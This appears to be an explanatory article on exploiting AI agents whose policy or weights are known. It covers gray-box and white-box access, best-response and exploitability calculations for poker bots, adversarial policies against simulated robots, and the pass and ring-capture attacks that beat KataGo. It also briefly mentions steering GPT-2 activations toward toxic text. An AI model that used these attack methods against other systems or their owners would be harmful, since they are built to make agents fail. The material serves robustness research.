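# Exploiting an AI opponent whose policy is fully known: best responses, adversarial policies and white-box attacks

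## What does a rival learn when it is given an agent's weights?

An agent exploits an opponent when it chooses its behavior to profit from the particular way that opponent behaves. For example, a poker player who notices that someone folds too often can bluff that person more. How much an agent can exploit an opponent depends on how much it knows about that opponent. Unlike a person's knowledge, what an AI agent has learned is stored in a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the agent in private as often as they like. Game theorists study how much a player can win against an opponent whose strategy it knows. Researchers in adversarial machine learning study the closely related problem of finding inputs on which a trained system fails.

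An agent might hand over its weights willingly. Suppose two AI agents would both gain from a deal, but each wants the better terms. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared such a pair to two corporations that can either trade with each other or merge. To merge, the AIs would build a third AI that optimizes a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical measures of how much each values any outcome) and transfer everything they own to it. A later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, presents this kind of merger as one reason to expect AIs to coordinate more easily than humans do. Before trading or merging, each agent wants to know what it is dealing with, so one agent, the discloser, offers its weights to the other, the rival, as proof of what it is.

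The forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* points out that which code a machine is running is an empirical fact, and receiving a copy of the code does not establish it. If the weights are genuine, however, the rival has an accurate model of the agent while the two are still bargaining.

Open-source game theory studies players that can inspect each other's programs. According to Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, these "programs" could be software, model weights, company bylaws or even constitutions. The classical theory assumes that each program receives the other's exact contents, though in most practical settings the players get only partial access. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives a small-scale example of full disclosure, in which agents built on language models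 write their strategies as Python programs and exchange the code before play starts. A rival can read a short Python program but mostly cannot read a neural network with billions of weights, so it will learn more by running the network than by looking at the weights.

### Policies, weights, activations and gradients

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. It is usually written π(a | x), the probability that the agent takes action a after observing x. For a language model, x is the text so far and a is the next token, a word or piece of a word. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities through many multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The weights are the learned numbers used in these calculations. Together with the architecture, which specifies how the calculations are connected, they determine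 the network's output probabilities for every possible input.

Consider a toy seller that looks at two features of a buyer's message: the price offered, x₁, in thousands of dollars, and the number of times the message contains the word "partner", x₂. It computes

z = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 4

and accepts the offer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights are 2, 0.5 and −4. The intermediate number z plays the part of an activation, a value that the network computes on its way from input to output; a large network has thousands of them in every layer. An offer of $1,500 that never mentions partners gives z = −1, so the seller accepts with probability 27%.

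The gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as each input changes. Near this offer, the acceptance probability rises by about 0.39 per extra thousand dollars and by about 0.10 per extra "partner". The buyer can exploit the second rate for free by adding words. A message with four "partners" in it raises z to 1 and the chance of acceptance to 73% at the same price. Without those words, the buyer would have had to offer $1,000 more to get the same result. Training can leave behind a quirk like this, which no engineer would write on purpose, and nobody would spot it by eye in a network of realistic size.

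### Five levels of access

At a minimum, a rival has records of the agent's past behavior. It can use them to count how often the agent accepted a certain kind of offer, or to train a network to imitate the agent. An estimate of a probability p from n cases has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), so if the agent accepts half of such offers, a hundred past cases give a standard error of five percentage points. A larger problem is that the records cover only situations that came up. They would not show the toy seller's weakness, for example, if no buyer had ever written "partner" four times.

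With query access, the rival chooses the inputs, including deliberately strange ones, and sees the outputs, such as a piece of text, a move, or a yes or no. It can also learn by practice. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained attackers in simulated contests between robots, where they saw the actions of their opponent, the victim, but none of its weights or activations. Because the victim's policy stayed fixed, the two-player game became a single-player problem. If the world moves from state s according to T(s, a_attacker, a_victim), and the victim's action always comes from the same policy π(· | s), then the victim is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker can learn which actions work best in that environment without reasoning about what the victim is thinking.

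Querying is slow, though. Estimating a 1% probability to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 10,000 queries. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and that providers' rate limits may keep a tester from getting statistically significant results.

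If the agent also returns its output probabilities, a rival can learn from one query what would otherwise take those 10,000. This matters most when the rival is searching for a message that produces a particular answer. Suppose a small change of wording raises the chance of that answer from 0.01% to 0.02%. A rival that sees the probabilities can keep the change and try another, whereas it would almost certainly miss the improvement if it saw only the answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers could also use the probabilities to work out details of the network's architecture, such as the width of its internal layers.

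*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) defines gray-box access as being able to run the victim's network on any input without being able to read its weights. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker has this access whenever it can run a copy of the victim. An attacker that plans several moves ahead would otherwise have to guess how the victim will reply, but with gray-box access it can run the victim's network on each position it considers and get the reply probabilities directly. Wang and colleagues used only this access to beat the Go program KataGo.

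A rival given an agent's weights has white-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines this as knowing the architecture and parameters, and being able to observe internal states and compute the gradient of any internal or output value. Having the weights can greatly reduce the work of finding gradients. An attacker who can only query a network with a thousand input numbers must nudge them one at a time to learn the gradient, which takes about a thousand and one queries. With the weights, a single backward pass gives all thousand rates of change, using roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

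These names are not standard, so a claim about "gray-box" attacks is easy to misread. Nasr and colleagues count queries that return probabilities as black-box access, while *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) calls the same access "gray box". In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but may be unable to run its network privately. Wang and colleagues' sense of the term is the one that fits a rival with a copy of the network.

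### What the file of weights supplies

A rival with an agent's weights can practice against a private copy, compute the agent's exact output probabilities for any input, and obtain its gradients and activations. An attack may need only one of these kinds of access.

A rival with the weights can practise its attack on a private copy of the agent. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps. A rival that did this against the live agent would be conspicuous, and the agent's owner could count its queries, slow them down, charge for them or cut them off. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about systems that developers serve through an interface they control, where practice may be costly or capped. On a private copy, the only limit is the rival's own computing budget, and the owner sees none of the failed attempts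 before facing an attack that works.

With exact probabilities, the rival can work out how likely the agent is to make each reply to any action, including actions nobody has tried. It can then calculate the average payoff of each of its options, which it needs to find a best response, the strategy with the highest average payoff against one fixed policy. It can also see rare actions that a sample of ordinary size would miss.

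Gradients show which changes to an input would change an output, and how strongly. Activations show something about how the agent represents its situation. Casper, Killian and colleagues built attackers for a simulated football game and gave them, at every step, some mix of the target's action probabilities, its activations and its estimate of how well it was doing. When one side's gain is the other's loss, reversing the sign of that estimate approximates the attacker's own prospects, which gives the attacker a forecast to learn from. It is less certain how much a rival can learn from the internals of a large model. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* describes such information as challenging to use because the networks are so complicated, and mostly covers methods that don't need it.

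An agent could share only part of this. Gray-box access gives the copy without the gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the reverse, "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on a system, including gradient computations, but cannot copy its parameters. The owner can then still watch and limit what the outsider does. Whether either arrangement protects the agent depends on whether real attacks rely mostly on gradients or on practice against it. If they rely mostly on gradients, the agent needs to guard its weights. If they rely mostly on practice, hiding the gradients protects very little, and an agent that lets strangers query it without limit has already given away much of what its weights would have revealed.

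### What the weights leave hidden

A rival with the weights knows how likely the agent is to take each action, but not which action it will sample. For example, the rival may know that the toy seller accepts a given message with probability 73%, but not whether the seller will accept this time. The agent loses this protection if it always takes its most probable action. The weights don't include the settings that control how the agent samples from its probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues list these settings as a separate item that a developer may or may not disclose.

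Nor do the weights contain what the agent is looking at. The football attackers could read the target's internals because both sides saw the same pitch; they fed the current state to the target's network and looked at the result. In poker or in a negotiation, part of the observation is private. The rival then has to average over what the agent might be seeing:

P(a) = Σₓ P(x) π(a | x)

An agent's weights help a rival infer the agent's private information from its actions, even though the weights don't contain that information. Suppose an agent accepts a first offer 90% of the time when its owner urgently needs cash and 30% of the time otherwise, and the rival thinks the two cases equally likely. Before the agent responds, the rival can only put the chance of acceptance at 60%. If the agent refuses, the rival can use Bayes' rule to lower the chance that the owner urgently needs cash from one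 in two to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or one in eight.

The weights also leave out everything that surrounds the network. A deployed language model works under a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs it), with tools, stored documents, input and output filters, and scaffolding, the software that turns single answers into long stretches of action. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats a company that deploys someone else's model as holding this outer layer without the weights, whereas a rival that receives only the weights lacks the outer layer. The missing layer can matter a lot, since scaffolding can change performance considerably while the model stays the same, as Charnock and colleagues note. Even in Go, the network is only part of the player. KataGo chooses its moves by a search that repeatedly consults the network, so the same weights make a weaker or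 stronger opponent depending on how long the search runs.

The file also goes out of date if the agent is retrained. Gleave and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both assume a victim that never changes, which is realistic for a system that its developers have tested and then frozen. A discloser that hasn't frozen its agent can retrain it the day after sending the file. Charnock and colleagues raise a milder version of this problem for safety testing, where a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the testers' version no longer matches the public one.

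### Messages and moves only

However much a rival knows about an agent, it can influence the agent only by sending messages or making moves through the channel they share. It cannot edit the copy of the weights that the agent runs on. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a trader, who can place orders that appear in another firm's market data but cannot alter third parties' orders in that feed.

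Without this limit, the question becomes trivial. Wang and colleagues discuss an attack on KataGo by Lan and colleagues (2022), which makes the program play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. They object that someone who could force moves on an opponent would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. For the same reason, several techniques from the white-box literature do not count as attacks on a discloser. In a second experiment, Casper, Killian and colleagues trained an adversary to alter the activations inside GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, so that it produced toxic text. A rival could do that to its own copy, but this would not change the behavior of the agent it faces.

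Such tampering can still help the rival indirectly. Casper, Kolt and colleagues describe fine-tuning, a short round of further training, as a way to bring out a model's dormant harmful abilities. A rival that found one in its private copy would know what to look for in the unaltered agent, but would still have to find a message that elicits the same behavior there.

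## How much can an opponent win by computing a best response?

A rival who knows an agent's exact action probabilities can try to compute a best response to its policy. No attack limited to legal moves can win more against that policy than a best response does, whether the attacker finds its moves through calculation, practice or gradients.

### Best response, game value and exploitability

Write σ for the agent's strategy, τ for the rival's, and u(σ, τ) for the agent's average payoff when the two meet. Suppose the game is zero-sum, so that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The rival then does best by making u as small as it can:

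BR(σ) = arg min_τ u(σ, τ)

An agent that expects such an opponent wants the strategy with the best worst case. The payoff it can secure in this way is the value of the game:

v = max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ)

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a strategy as the gap between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against its best response:

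ε(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ)

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round, choosing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A rival that always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round on average. Always playing rock would earn it 0, and always playing scissors would lose it 0.25. The value of the game is 0, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25. If the agent instead plays each move a third of the time, every reply wins, draws and loses equally often, so every reply averages 0.

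The rival doesn't need to randomize, because a mixture of moves earns a weighted average of what each move earns alone, and that can't exceed what the best move earns. Schmid (2021) shows in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that even in games played over many moves, there is always a best response that picks a single action in each situation.

In an ordinary game, each player's best strategy depends on the other's. When the agent's policy is fixed, its rival instead faces a single-player problem, which is much easier to solve than a game. Gleave and colleagues' attackers faced this kind of problem.

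### Why an equilibrium strategy loses nothing by being known

The equal mix in rock-paper-scissors is one case of a general result about two-player zero-sum games. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem:

max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ) = min_τ max_σ u(σ, τ)

On the left-hand side, the agent commits to a strategy and the rival chooses its reply knowing that strategy. On the right-hand side, the rival commits first and the agent replies. The theorem states that both orders give the same payoff, so a player that chooses well loses nothing by going first.

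The result carries over to equilibrium strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (σ*, τ*) from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Schmid proves that in two-player zero-sum games, each strategy in such a pair also has the best possible worst-case payoff. So u(σ*, τ) ≥ v for every τ, including any τ that a rival chooses with full knowledge of σ*. A rival that had never seen σ* could still hold the agent to v by playing τ*, so disclosing σ* doesn't lower the agent's guaranteed payoff.

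The result assumes that the rival knows the agent's probabilities but not the move it will draw from them. This second condition is unnecessary in games like chess and Go, where both players see everything, because at least one optimal strategy never randomizes.

The agent may still give up some winnings above v. Schmid points out that an agent following an equilibrium strategy can gain from an opponent's mistakes, though it won't necessarily do so. A weak opponent that receives the weights can calculate good replies and stop making those mistakes. The guarantee fails with three or more players, who may each follow a different equilibrium and all do badly. In games that are not zero-sum, an agent can even gain from having its policy known.

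Whether the theorem protects an actual AI agent depends on how close its policy is to an equilibrium. Measuring that requires computing or approximating a best response to the policy.

### Exact computation

When both players can see the whole position, the rival can compute a best response by backward induction, which means starting from the ends of the game and working back. Let V(h) be the rival's expected payoff after the sequence of moves h, and let ha be that sequence followed by action a. At the end of the game, V(h) is the payoff. Earlier on,

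V(h) = max_a V(ha) when the rival is to move

V(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) V(ha) when the agent is to move

and chance events work like the agent's moves, with the odds of the cards or dice in place of π. The rival needs only one pass through the game.

Private information complicates this. Suppose the agent and the rival each put $1 into a pot. The agent draws a winning or a losing card with equal chance, looks at it, and may bet another $1, after which the rival must call or fold. The agent always bets a winning card. With a losing card it bluffs with probability b and otherwise gives up the pot. If the rival calls, it gains $3 against a bluff and loses $1 against a winning card. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a bet is a bluff is b/(1 + b), so calling is worth

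(3b − 1)/(1 + b)

compared with 0 for folding. A rival that finds b = 0.5 in its copy of the agent should always call, and one that finds b = 0.2 should always fold. At b = 1/3 the two options are worth the same, and knowing b gains the rival nothing. Compared with that, an agent that bluffs half the time loses about 8 cents a hand to a rival that knows it, and an agent that never bluffs loses about 33 cents.

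In a longer game, the rival does the same calculation over many steps. For each hand the agent might hold, the rival multiplies the probabilities of the actions the agent has taken so far. It then uses these products as weights when averaging over the possible endings.

Johanson and colleagues computed best responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the rules fix the size of every bet. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, so a computer that examined three billion a second would need ten years. They instead walked through only the public part of the game, the bets and shared cards, and handled all of a player's possible private hands (up to 1,326) together at each point. They estimate that this made the computation about 110 times faster. Sorting hands by strength sped up the final comparisons 7.7 times,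 and treating equivalent suits as one shrank the public tree by a factor of 21.5. With these changes, each strategy took 76 processor-days to evaluate, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written as mb/g, mbb/h or mBB/h. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. At a table with a $2 big blind, 100 mb/g is 20 cents a hand. A player who always folds loses an average of 750 mb/g, because they lose the big blind in half of the hands and the small blind, which is half the size, in the other half. Strong professionals aim to win at least 50 mb/g.

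Johanson and colleagues applied the method to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program in it.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mb/g) | Exploitability (mb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

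Match results are a poor guide to how much each program could lose to an opponent that knew its policy. Rockhopper beat Hyperborean.IRO by 3 mb/g but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings, even though a best response would have won 399 mb/g against it. A developer who used tournament results to choose which agent to disclose could easily pick one that is highly exploitable.

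More training doesn't always make a program less exploitable either. Most of these programs came from solving a simplified version of poker that groups similar hands together. As Johanson and colleagues ran the solving algorithm for longer, exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose, although it kept falling in the simplified game. They compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

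They also doubt that an adversary who didn't know the complete strategy in advance could win even the 135 mb/g available against the least exploitable program. If they are right, disclosing its strategy would have made that program lose a good deal more. But this is their judgment, because they computed what a fully informed opponent would win and did not test a less informed one.

### A one-step search against no-limit programs

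The program Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em in 2015, using more than 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes of storage (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*). Even an opponent who knew its full strategy could win almost nothing against it. Limit hold'em has around 10^14 decision points, but the no-limit version played in the competition, where players can bet any number of their chips, has more than 10^160, which is too many to traverse in full.

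Lisý and Bowling instead play against the program with a short calculation at each turn, which they call local best response:

1. At the start of a hand, give equal probability to every pair of private cards the program could hold.
2. Each time the program acts, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.
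3. For each bet under consideration, use the program's own probabilities to calculate how often it would fold, and which hands it would continue with.
4. Value the bet as if neither player will bet again, and choose the option with the highest expected payoff, folding if none is positive.

For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the rival has a poor hand with a 20% chance of winning if both players simply check to the end. Checking is worth 2 chips. The rival sees from its copy that the program would fold 60% of its possible hands to a bet of 10, and that its own hand would beat the remaining ones only 10% of the time. The bet is worth

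0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 3.2 chips

so the rival should bluff.

Lisý and Bowling tested local best response against two versions of Hyperborean, from 2013 and 2014, and against Slumbot and Act1, which had finished second and third in the 2016 competition. With 97.5% confidence, each program was exploitable for more than 3,180 mBB/h, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Yet less than 24 mBB/h separated the top three programs in their matches against each other. Match results were again a poor guide to exploitability, since Slumbot had beaten Act1 but lost more to local best response.

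Most of the losses came from the way the programs grouped similar hands together. Local best response won thousands of mBB/h against both Slumbot and Act1 using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, which those programs had almost certainly prepared for. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that didn't group hands but had learned to play with just those four actions. An exact best response limited to the same four actions would have won only 90 mBB/h from it. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, local best response won 2,403 mBB/h, because the program had no good reply to bets it had never trained on.

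Since local best response plays legal poker, it can never win more on average than a true best response, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. The bound can be far too low. When restricted to the same four actions, local best response lost 536 mBB/h to that last program. It also tends to bet too much too early. When Lisý and Bowling let it choose freely among the 56 bets from the first round, it won 619 mBB/h from the 2013 Hyperborean. When they made it check or call through the first two rounds, it won 5,062 mBB/h, about eight times as much.

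The attack relies heavily on private access to the program. For each bet it considers, it needs to know how the program would respond with every hand the program might hold. With 56 bets, this can take about 74,000 times as much computation as playing a normal hand. An attacker can get these responses by running a copy of the program, but not by playing a live opponent, which acts only on the hand it holds. If the program's exact probabilities are hard to obtain, the attacker can estimate them by averaging repeated samples. The method doesn't require gradients or inspecting the weights.

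### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about how poker hands play out, and other games lack an obvious equivalent. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the rule of thumb with a neural network that learns from practice games against the fixed agent. They combined it with a tree search, which tries out possible continuations before each move. The rival's turn goes as follows:

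1. Use the agent's policy and Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each hidden state, such as each hand the agent might hold.
2. Draw one hidden state at random according to those probabilities.
3. Play forward from it in simulation. On the rival's own turns, favor moves that have done well so far or that the network recommends, while giving some attention to neglected ones. On the agent's turns, draw the move from the agent's own policy.
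4. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, let the network estimate the final payoff. If the game has ended, use the real payoff.
5. Record the result, repeat many times, and choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.

After each practice game, the network trains to predict the game's outcome and the moves that the search rated highest, so the next search starts from better estimates. In effect, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a very good model of the environment, because the model includes the opponent.

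In games small enough for an exact best response to be computed, the learned responses earned almost as much. Against four crude strategies in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, they earned 99% or 100% of what an exact best response would. Timbers and colleagues also tested the method against harder opponents, made by running an equilibrium-finding algorithm for only ten rounds. Against these, the learned responses earned 95.7% to 99.9% of the exact figure in three small versions of the card game Goofspiel, and 94.9% to 99.9% on four small maps of Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a fugitive.

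In limit hold'em, the learned response can be compared with local best response. Timbers and colleagues add up the losses from both seats, so always folding scores 1,500 instead of 750. On that scale, a program that acts at random has an exact exploitability of 8,800. Against that program, the learned response scored 7,960 and local best response scored 5,690.

Two agents with nearly the same exploitability can differ in how hard they are to exploit. In Leduc poker, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from seven rounds of the equilibrium-finding algorithm has 1.01. Timbers and colleagues found that their method took longer to learn to beat the second strategy. A rival with little time or computing power might never find the weakness. These limits could matter, since the group used about 128 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate the practice games for each experiment.

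The method did less well against a strong no-limit program. Timbers and colleagues used it to win 1,259 mbb/h from a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response won 763 mbb/h from the original when it could use its 56 bets from the start, but 4,020 mbb/h, more than three times the result of Timbers and colleagues, when Lisý and Bowling allowed those bets only later in the hand. A general method can therefore miss most of what a specialized one finds. When an attack of this kind wins only a little, the agent may be robust, or the attacker may not have learned enough.

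Timbers and colleagues trained attackers to play Go against two versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. The versions differed in how they learned to evaluate positions, and one beat the other in about three-quarters of their games. The attackers won roughly 40% of games against the stronger version and 20% against the weaker one, so the stronger version looked easier to exploit.

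Neither figure represents a strong attack, though. A rival with a copy of AlphaZero could win half the games without any training by playing the copy against the original and taking each color half the time. Timbers and colleagues raised the attackers' results to around 90% by training them in stages, starting against an AlphaZero that ran one simulation before each move and working up to 800. Wang and colleagues, describing the same experiments, report a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% when it examined 800 positions before each move. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 positions per move plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

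The attackers did this with an imperfect model of AlphaZero. Their search drew AlphaZero's replies straight from its network, while the real AlphaZero searched before it moved. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the method could work with even less access, using probabilities estimated from repeated queries or from an imitation of the agent. The response would probably be weaker, but whatever it won would still be a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. The search that Wang and colleagues used to beat KataGo works in much the same way.

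### Responding during play

Training a network against each new opponent takes too long for a program that must respond within seconds. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) addresses this problem for games with hidden information. Such a program looks only a few moves ahead and estimates the rest. Earlier methods assumed in that estimate that both players would play perfectly from then on, which ignores most of what the program knows about its opponent. Milec and colleagues give the example of an opponent that hears "please let me win" and always gives up some moves later. A search that stops even one move before the opponent gives up will never discover that the phrase works.

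Their own method prepares a small set of ways the rival might continue. Where the search stops, the method plays each one against the model of the opponent, averages the outcomes, and lets the rival choose among these continuations. If the rival is certain of its model, it can then find its response by backward induction in one pass through the searched part of the game.

In a small game of Battleships, each player hides one ship on a two-by-two grid, and the players take turns shooting. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the game is worth 0.25 to the player who shoots first. The opponent shoots at random but always leaves the top-left corner until last, so the first player can win every game by hiding its ship there. An earlier method earned only 0.25 when it looked one or two of the opponent's moves ahead. It found the winning strategy when it looked three moves ahead, while the new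 method found it at a depth of one.

The advantage depends on where the opponent's mistakes lie. In Leduc poker, Milec and colleagues tested their method against an opponent that only checked or folded in the first round of betting and only bet or called in the second. Their method won 2.3 chips a game, compared with 1 for the older method. Against a thousand randomly generated strategies, their method won 2.54 and the older one 2.48. Their method also worked in a five-by-five version of Battleships with more than 10^50 possible histories, where it found the corner that the opponent avoided. However, Milec and colleagues had chosen the prepared strategies by hand, and the opponent's weakness was obvious.

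A rival that plays a best response can itself be exploited. Always playing paper wins 0.25 points a round against the agent that favors rock, but loses one point a round to an opponent that switches to scissors. The rival runs this risk because its copy of the agent may be out of date or not genuine. Milec and colleagues model this uncertainty by assuming that the rival faces the known opponent with probability q and, with probability 1 − q, an opponent that knows the rival's strategy and plays the best response to it.

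In rock-paper-scissors the rival can also compromise between full exploitation and safety. If it plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, it earns about 0.17 a round from the agent that favors rock and loses at most 0.33 a round to anyone. That is two-thirds of the gain from always playing paper, for one-third of the risk. The rival should play the safe equal mix when q is below 2/3, this compromise when q is between 2/3 and 8/9, and paper every time when q is higher. It therefore needs to be nearly 90% sure that its copy is genuine and up to date before it should exploit the agent fully.

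## How did weak players beat superhuman Go programs?

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute an exact best response to a strong Go program. An attacker has to learn from practice games instead, and what it learns may look nothing like good play. An early example came from simulated robots.

### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from a public collection of robot controllers. Each controller had trained by self-play, against older versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for less than 3% as many steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They had access only to the victim's actions, and they learned from a reward at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

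In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of contests, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. So the adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of contests, so unfamiliar sights alone did not make the runner lose.

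The attack worked less well when the attacker had less freedom. In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of contests, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normally trained opponents did. It was weaker still in sumo between four-legged robots, where the victim observes 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its input. That is plausible, but a four-legged robot may also be harder to topple.

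Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell to around 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner.

### Training against a frozen copy of KataGo

These robots were not especially capable, so they might have failed only because they were poorly trained. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and many professionals had used it for years.

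KataGo's network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each move. KataGo's strength depends on its visits, the number of positions its search examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 visits it plays better than any human.

KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in a similar way, with three changes:

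1. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate the victim.
2. When the adversary's search looked ahead, it drew the victim's replies from the victim's network, as in the attacks on AlphaZero.
3. The opponents got harder over time. The adversary started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. In the longest run, it then faced the newest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

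The gradual start mattered because the adversary began with random weights and would otherwise have lost almost every game. Its network also remained small, needing about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

Although anyone can download KataGo's weights, Wang and colleagues limited themselves to gray-box access. They computed no gradients through KataGo's network, and they didn't start the adversary from a copy of it because that would have required the weights. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) kept the same restriction in their follow-up experiments in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

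Wang and colleagues propose one variant that would need KataGo's weights. The attacker would further train a copy of KataGo's network to predict how KataGo replies to the adversary. They report no results for it. They also examined KataGo's activations, but only to understand why an attack they had already found worked.

The experiments therefore show what an attacker can achieve by practicing against a private copy of the victim, but not how much gradients would have helped. The longer of the two main training runs took about a million games. If the adversary made around a hundred moves in each game and simulated at least a hundred replies before each move, it would have run the victim's network more than ten billion times.

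### Tricking KataGo into passing

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones could not have survived and remove them before counting. Games between programs need an automatic scoring rule, and under the one Wang and colleagues used, an empty region belongs to a player only if it borders no stones of the other color.

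The first adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few stones inside KataGo's area. Then it passed. KataGo was far ahead by human standards, so it passed too, and the game ended. But the scattered stones were still on the board, so most of KataGo's empty space bordered both colors and counted for neither player, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

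The attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training the attack took 20.4 days on a single V100 GPU, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, when one more pass would end the game with KataGo losing by an average of 86 points.

Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, because KataGo would have won under human scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under variants of the automatic rules and was set to play by them, with its options for human-style play turned off. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, add that the weakness was absent under human rules largely by luck. The objection is fair as a point about how well KataGo understands Go, but it matters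 less to a rival, who only needs to win under the rules in force.

This attack, however, won no games once KataGo used at least 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost every game. They repeated the training against the patched version and got a very different attack.

### Capturing a ring of stones

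Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. An opponent who fills all of them captures the group and removes it from the board. A player must therefore track how many liberties each large group has left, and save a threatened group by connecting it to a safe one or capturing some of the stones that surround it.

The second attack exploits KataGo's misjudgment of groups that form a closed ring:

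1. The adversary places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo dominates.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it, which gains enough points to win the game.

In a game that Wang and colleagues analyze, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began closing in from outside at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a single obvious move, which Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture,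 often until just one move before.

Wang and colleagues report these win rates for the strongest version of the adversary, which always used 600 visits per move:

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched against passing | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched against passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
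| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
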